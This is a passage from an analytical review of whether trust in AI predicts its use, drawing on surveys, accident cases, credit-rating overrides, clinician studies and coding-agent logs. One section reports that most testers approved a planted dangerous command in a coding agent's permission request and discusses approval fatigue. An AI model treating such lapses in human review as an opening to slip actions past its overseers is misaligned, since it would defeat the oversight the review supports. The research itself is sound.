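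*The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 563 Chinese undergraduates about their knowledge of AI, anxiety about it and trust in it. Students who knew more about AI were less anxious about it, and this relationship was stronger among those who trusted AI more (the interaction between knowledge and trust had a coefficient of −0.11). The relationship between knowledge and anxiety did not differ detectably between science and humanities students.

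Trust goes with lower anxiety both among students who know little about AI and among those who know a lot, but the difference is larger among those who know more. On an anxiety scale that runs from 21 to 105, students one standard deviation above average in trust are less anxious than students one standard deviation below, by about 9 points if they know little about AI and about 19 points if they know a lot. Li and colleagues' coefficients fit this description better than their own interpretation, which is that trust protects students with little knowledge from anxiety.

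A business-school thesis, *Trust as a Moderator in the Influence of AI Technology Readiness* (2024), surveyed 213 workers. Trust moderated only one of the relationships it tested, the one between a positive outlook on technology and the use of AI for specialised tasks, and that result could easily be due to chance.

No interaction in these four studies has replicated. Only two of the studies tested the same product, and they disagree about its sign.

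### One person, one sitting

The main weakness of nearly all this work is that each person reports both their trust and their intention in the same questionnaire, within a few minutes. Someone in a good mood may rate everything higher, and someone who has just said they trust a tool may feel they ought to say they will use it. The questions can also resemble each other. In Huang and colleagues' survey, one trust item is about the tool supporting the student's learning, and one intention item is about continuing to use it for that purpose.

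Suppose such influences make up a share s of the variation in both scores. If the attitudes themselves have a correlation of r, the researchers will observe

observed correlation = s + (1 − s)·r

If shared influences accounted for 20% of the variance in each measure, a figure invented for illustration, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.44, about the size of the pooled path from trust to intention. Random errors in people's answers lower the observed correlation, but structural equation models usually correct for these errors and leave the shared influences in.

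Researchers often test for this problem with Harman's single-factor test, which checks whether one underlying factor explains more than 40% of the variation in all the answers. The largest factor explained 22% in Huang and colleagues' survey and 27% in Li and colleagues' survey, and both teams concluded that the bias was not serious.

The test is too lenient to support that conclusion. Suppose that in a questionnaire like Huang and colleagues', which measures 14 attitudes with four items each, answers about different attitudes are linked only by respondents' tendency to agree, which accounts for 20% of the variation in every answer. If items on the same attitude correlate at 0.75, the largest factor will explain about 24% of the variation, well below the limit. Yet every pair of attitudes will correlate at about 0.25 solely because of that tendency.

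A meta-analysis of 104 articles on trust in AI, in Yu's thesis, offers some evidence of how large the inflation might be. The correlation between an AI's performance and people's trust was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In a correlational study the same person often rates both the AI's performance and their own trust, whereas in an experiment the researcher sets the performance. Part of the gap may also arise because experimenters compared systems that differed too little to affect trust much.

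That comparison is about what leads to trust. Yu found much less on what trust leads to, with only one or two effects for most outcomes.

*Trust in AI Revisited* describes a survey of 97 employees of a Swiss bank that used the same items and methods as an earlier study of students and ChatGPT. The results largely matched those of the earlier study, which makes it less likely that the original findings were peculiar to students. But if answering both sets of questions together inflated the correlation in the first study, it will have done so again in the second.

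A better design would measure people's trust in one month and use the tool's own records to measure their use of it in the next. Li and colleagues similarly recommend following people over time and including records of use and task performance.

### From intention to use

Few surveys have such records, but some ask people how much they use AI. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports results from a survey of 934 people, adjusted for age, education, years of internet use and other characteristics. The table shows these alongside other results on trust. Patton's figure is the weighted average correlation from her review of earlier experiments on automation.

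| What trust predicts | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Intention to use AI, developers | 0.49 |
| Intention to use AI, 40 studies combined | 0.43 |
| Reported frequency of AI use, China | 0.31 |
| Reported breadth of AI use, China | 0.18 |
| Dependence on automation in experiments (Patton) | 0.15 |

Trust is most strongly associated with plans to use AI, less with reported use, and least with observed behaviour. The exact differences mean little because the rows cover different people and systems, and some are adjusted for other variables while the last is not. But we would expect this order if part of the link between trust and intention came from asking about both in the same questionnaire.

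This is also what we would expect if people only partly carry out their intentions. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* reports an average path of 0.52 from intention to use. If trust affects use only through intention, multiplying that by the pooled 0.43 between trust and intention gives 0.22 between trust and use, which falls between the two Chinese figures. Trust would then account for about 5% of the variation in use, before any correction for shared answers.

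The 0.52 is itself probably too high, because use in these surveys is mostly self-reported. In one student survey, *A two-step structural equation modeling and explainable machine learning framework*, the path from intention to "actual behavior" was 0.82. Students who fall ill, change courses or find that a teacher has banned the tool will not do what they intended, so a figure that high suggests that students gave much the same answers to both sets of questions.

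The Chinese survey gives a similar hint. Trust was far more strongly related to people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI (0.69) than to how often they said they used it. People who understand AI may really trust it more, but general enthusiasm for AI can also influence how people rate their knowledge more easily than how often they say they use it.

When the researchers entered the questionnaire's three trust subscales into the same model, one was associated with less frequent and less varied use of AI. An overall trust score can therefore hide a subscale that is related to use in the opposite direction from the others.

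### Trust and use in the wider public

Student surveys recruit people who are easy to reach and already use AI. Huang and colleagues, for instance, had students forward a link to one another. Surveys in which interviewers visit people at home can include those who avoid AI or don't use the internet at all. *Beyond Risk Reduction* uses one such survey, a national one in China in 2024 and 2025 with 10,294 valid responses from 31 provinces. Interviewers asked about 11 applications of AI, including medical robots and self-driving vehicles, and about trust, benefits and risks.

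The researchers asked whether perceiving more risk always makes people less accepting of AI, or whether people can accept AI and stay wary of it. The usual models can't easily represent the second possibility because they include only one path from perceived risk to intention, either positive or negative. But people who use a chatbot every day have more chances to notice its mistakes than people who have never used one, so their perceived risk could rise with use.

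Neither Chinese survey can show whether trust and use have risen or fallen together, because each compares different people in a single period. Users can trust AI more than non-users do even while average trust falls and use grows. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults use AI, and average trust is 70 out of 100 among users and 40 among everyone else, which gives a national average of 52. Two years later, employers have built AI into ordinary office software, and 60% of adults use it. Many of the new users have doubts, so average trust among users has fallen to 60. Among the rest it is now 35, and the national average is 50.

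In both years of this example, users trust AI far more than non-users do, so a survey in either year would find a strong positive correlation between trust and use. But from the first year to the second, use rises by half while trust falls slightly. A government that saw only the first survey might conclude that it had to raise trust before more people would use AI, although here use spread without a rise in trust. To tell whether trust leads people to use AI, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and ask each time whether they had chosen to use AI or had no alternative.

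## Observation of systems in use

Accident reports and usage logs, unlike surveys, record decisions in which a mistake could wreck a ship or delete a company's files. But deadlines, managers and habits also affect what people do at work, so people may use a system they doubt or avoid one they think is good.

### A cruise ship and a paper mill

Besides the Airbus crash, Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse, the paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, comes from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 work.

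The grounding shows that the crew relied on a failed system and what the consequences were, but not how much they trusted it. They might have failed to intervene because they had complete faith in the system, because they were busy, or because each officer assumed that another was checking. Nobody measured the officers' trust before the accident, and knowing how the voyage ended could have influenced anything they said about it later.

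Accidents are also a biased sample. Suppose the crews of 100 ships trust and rely on their navigation systems equally, and one ship's system fails. Investigators will examine only that crew's reliance. To learn whether more trusting crews have more accidents, researchers would also need to know how much the crews that arrived safely trusted their systems.

The paper mills seem to be better evidence about trust, since people usually have a reason for rejecting a machine. Lee and See cite Zuboff's work as evidence that trust in automation matters outside the laboratory. But an operator might reject a controller for reasons other than distrust, such as confidence in his own skill or fear for his job. If he fears for his job, a better controller could make him resist more.

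### Credit ratings that staff could override

Company records let researchers compare many decisions, including those that caused no trouble. Williams (2020), in *The Role of Complexity Within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, analysed 4,940 credit ratings from an organisation that assesses its clients' finances. For each client, a decision aid selected a statistical model, estimated the chance of default within 12 months and converted it to a rating. Staff could accept the rating or start a process to override it. The 250 randomly sampled users overrode 512 ratings (10.4%) in the summer of 2019.

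Senior staff accepted the decision aid's ratings more often. Each step up a five-rank hierarchy of job titles multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.46, which would raise an acceptance rate of 90% to about 93%. Williams had expected the opposite, based on a theory that experienced people generally rely less on decision aids. Staff were less likely to accept ratings from more complex models, by about a third of a percentage point for each extra component. How often someone had used the aid made no detectable difference.

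Williams did not measure trust, and each result has possible explanations besides trust. Senior staff may trust the aid more, but they may also have less time to dispute a rating. People may distrust a complex model because they can't follow it, or the organisation may use complex models for unusual clients, whose ratings more often need correcting. The analysis does not show which overrides were right, so it can't separate resistance from good judgement.

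Acceptance also depended heavily on which model produced the rating. Williams's figures imply that differences between users account for about 28% of the variation in the tendency to accept, and differences between the models each user worked with account for another 36%. A general attitude to the aid could therefore explain only part of users' behaviour. Users may have trusted some models more than others, which would be an example of functional specificity, or some models may have made more mistakes.

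The 10.4% probably understates resistance. Williams excluded 100,619 of the 129,614 ratings in the original data. In some of these cases, the computer had produced the rating without giving anyone a choice. In others, staff had used an authorised workaround to rate the client on their own judgement. Staff who used the workaround every time relied on the aid least, but they would not appear in the remaining data at all. Overriding a rating also took extra work, so some people may have accepted ratings they disagreed with.

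### Pilots and a system that takes the controls

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground and steers it away. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation with figures from 2017, traces the system's development back to at least 1983 and describes fierce resistance from pilots, even though it could save their lives. The Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

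*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of a study that used semi-structured interviews to follow F-16 pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes a large survey of pilots' views by the same researchers, as well as the system's first rescue of an F-16, in Syria. *Distrust of Automation* lists four confirmed rescues and attributes the growth of trust to the system's visibility and transparency, repeated redesign, and extensive interviews and surveys of pilots.

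A rescue shows that Auto-GCAS works, but it is little evidence that the pilot trusted it. The system acts when the pilot has failed to, so it can save a pilot who opposed its installation. A better sign of trust would be whether pilots leave it on when they are free to turn it off. It would also be useful to know whether they fly closer to the ground because they expect it to save them, since that reliance could cancel some of the benefit.

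Rescues are also so rare that most pilots will only hear about them. A pilot who starts to trust the system after hearing about the rescue in Syria has gained what Hoff and Bashir call initial learned trust, in this case from the system's reputation, even if he has flown with it for months. Researchers can learn why a pilot trusts the system from interviews, but not from flight records. But pilots may hesitate to tell a researcher working with the Air Force that they distrust equipment it has installed.

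### Clinicians who check and clinicians who refuse

Doctors can also have reasons to reject advice they believe is right. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which clinicians often resisted correct AI recommendations because their profession had no agreed standards for using AI, which left them uncertain and worried about their reputations.

People may check an AI's advice even when they trust it. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) describes a study of 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. In interaction logs, the nine senior clinicians verified the system's output more actively than the seven juniors. Yet the seniors' average trust was 5.37 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for the juniors. The groups are too small to show that seniors trusted the system more, but there is no sign that they trusted it less. In the experiments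 that Patton reviewed, people with more trust tended to monitor automation less. The results may differ because these clinicians could inspect the medical evidence behind the advice, and finding it sound could strengthen their trust.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an agentic version of OpenAI's o3 model with an ordinary one. Physicians ranked the answers by how much they would rely on them, and the study counted an answer as trusted only if the physician ranked it first.

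| | Wrong answers that physicians trusted | Right answers that physicians did not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic version | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary version | 27.4% | 52.9% |

The study calls the right-hand column AI aversion, but a ranking normally has only one first place. When both versions were right, at least one had to count as untrusted, even if the physician would have followed either. The 52.9% may therefore mostly reflect a preference for the agentic version. It is even weaker evidence of how often doctors override AI when treating patients, because ranking an answer second has no consequences.

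### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's behalf, often after asking permission. They provide a much larger record of decisions with real consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

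Anthropic suggests that users gradually came to trust the agent, but notes that its default settings required approval for every action, so some users may just have taken time to change them. The rise in automatic approval might also occur without anyone changing their behaviour. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have used it less or stopped using it.

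Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still watching it. That is plausible, though people who no longer approve actions in advance have to correct the agent later. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users left the agent alone in more than 90% of turns.

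Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks, where one might expect people to be more careful. Among actions that other companies' software took through Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. It would be odd if people trusted the models more on harder tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, which is a matter of convenience rather than trust. It adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

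By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not by itself show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were not agreeing to everything.

In an experiment in the same publication, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

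Most of the people who approved the command had probably stopped reading the requests, since it was clearly dangerous. Fatigue could explain this, but so could trust, because 50 harmless requests are evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Anthropic published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace most manual approvals by default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written by Gomes and McPeak for Cursor, another coding tool, makes the same point about repeated requests and also presents an alternative to manual approval.

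In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners for their reasons. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| More likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| More likely to grant permission if they trust the tool or its vendor | 57% |
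| Sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42% |
| Have become less careful about permission requests over time | 34% |
| Watch the agent less after it has proved reliable | 32% |

Trust is clearly one of the reasons, but the most common reason in the table concerns the environment the agent runs in. A programmer who lets an agent work freely in an isolated copy of a project may trust the isolation more than the agent. One interviewee said he stopped reviewing when he had three hours to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues warn developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a sign of growing trust or of what the user will want in future.

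*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people approve actions despite their doubts. In a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and those who did not (67%). Yet 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned about leaking passwords and other secrets.

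Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without review more often than those who did not (70% against 43%). The difference remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about such problems should reduce trust, so if approval simply reflected trust, these developers would have approved fewer actions without review. Perhaps people who approve freely run into more problems of their own. Wu and colleagues asked about concern, not trust, and all their figures are self-reported, but the figures suggest that worry alone does not make people review more.

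Reviewing every request may also take more time than people have. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If it asked for permission once a minute and a proper review took 30 seconds, reviewing would take ten of those hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that in 80 of them users had let the agent act without asking for permission. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

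In 31 reports, the request did not make clear what the user was approving. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Even a careful user can't judge the risk from such a request, so approval shows only that they wanted the work to continue.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have started in a mode where an automated check approves or blocks most actions, unless the user or the team's administrator has chosen another mode. Any later rise in actions that no person reviewed will partly reflect how many people kept this default.

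### Students who doubt AI and use it anyway

Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students. The students compared human and AI explanations, some of them wrong, of electrical engineering problems, first without labels and then with labels that were either correct or swapped. They also talked about where they go for help.

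The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more competent than AI, but said they avoided asking them because they feared seeming stupid or being a nuisance. They knew AI makes things up and thought it was bad at mathematics, yet they used it more. One said if she was stuck at two in the morning, AI was her only option. Another said she could check its answers privately without anyone judging her, and said she used it more than she probably should.

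Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, with trust depending on competence and reliance on social factors. Eight interviews can show that this pattern exists but not how common it is, and nobody logged how much the students used either source. The students' choices are also compatible with trust having an effect. Let V be the value of a right answer to a student, T the chance she gives a source of being right, and C the cost of asking it, including delay and embarrassment. She will choose AI over a teaching assistant when

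T(assistant) − T(AI) < [C(assistant) − C(AI)] / V

Suppose she expects the assistant to be right 95% of the time and the AI 75%, a right answer is worth 10 points to her, and she loses 3 more points by asking the assistant than by asking the AI. The difference in trust is 0.20, which is below the threshold of 3/10, or 0.30, so she asks the AI. If her trust in the AI fell to 60%, the difference would be 0.35 and she would ask the assistant. Her original choice therefore shows only that the difference in trust was less than 0.30. If a right answer were worth 30 points, the threshold would be 0.10 and she would ask the assistant even with her original level of trust. Voluntary use is stronger evidence of trust when a mistake would have serious consequences.

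### Why use is weak evidence of trust

Use of an AI is especially weak evidence of trust when no other help is available. At two in the morning, the student can either ask the AI or get no help. If she loses half a point by asking and a right answer is still worth 10, asking makes sense even if she thinks the AI has only a 10% chance of being right. Her question would look the same in a log as one from someone who trusted the AI completely.

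Speed also affects reliance, especially when people can check the result. A programmer may accept code she expects to be wrong a third of the time if a test will expose the mistake within seconds. She is hardly vulnerable to the error, so she needs little trust by Lee and See's definition. If the tests are poor, she may be relying on the agent more than she realises, but the log of accepted code would look the same.

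Fear of judgement makes people more reluctant to ask another person for help, so it can change how much they use AI without changing what they think of it. If a university let students ask teaching assistants questions anonymously, as Pal and colleagues recommend, students might use AI less while trusting it as much as before. Someone who saw only the AI's usage figures could mistake this for a loss of trust.

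Workplace demands can increase or reduce people's use of a system. If staff can't meet their deadlines without it, high use mostly reflects what their employer wants. Fear of blame can discourage use, so two people who trust the system equally may behave in opposite ways.
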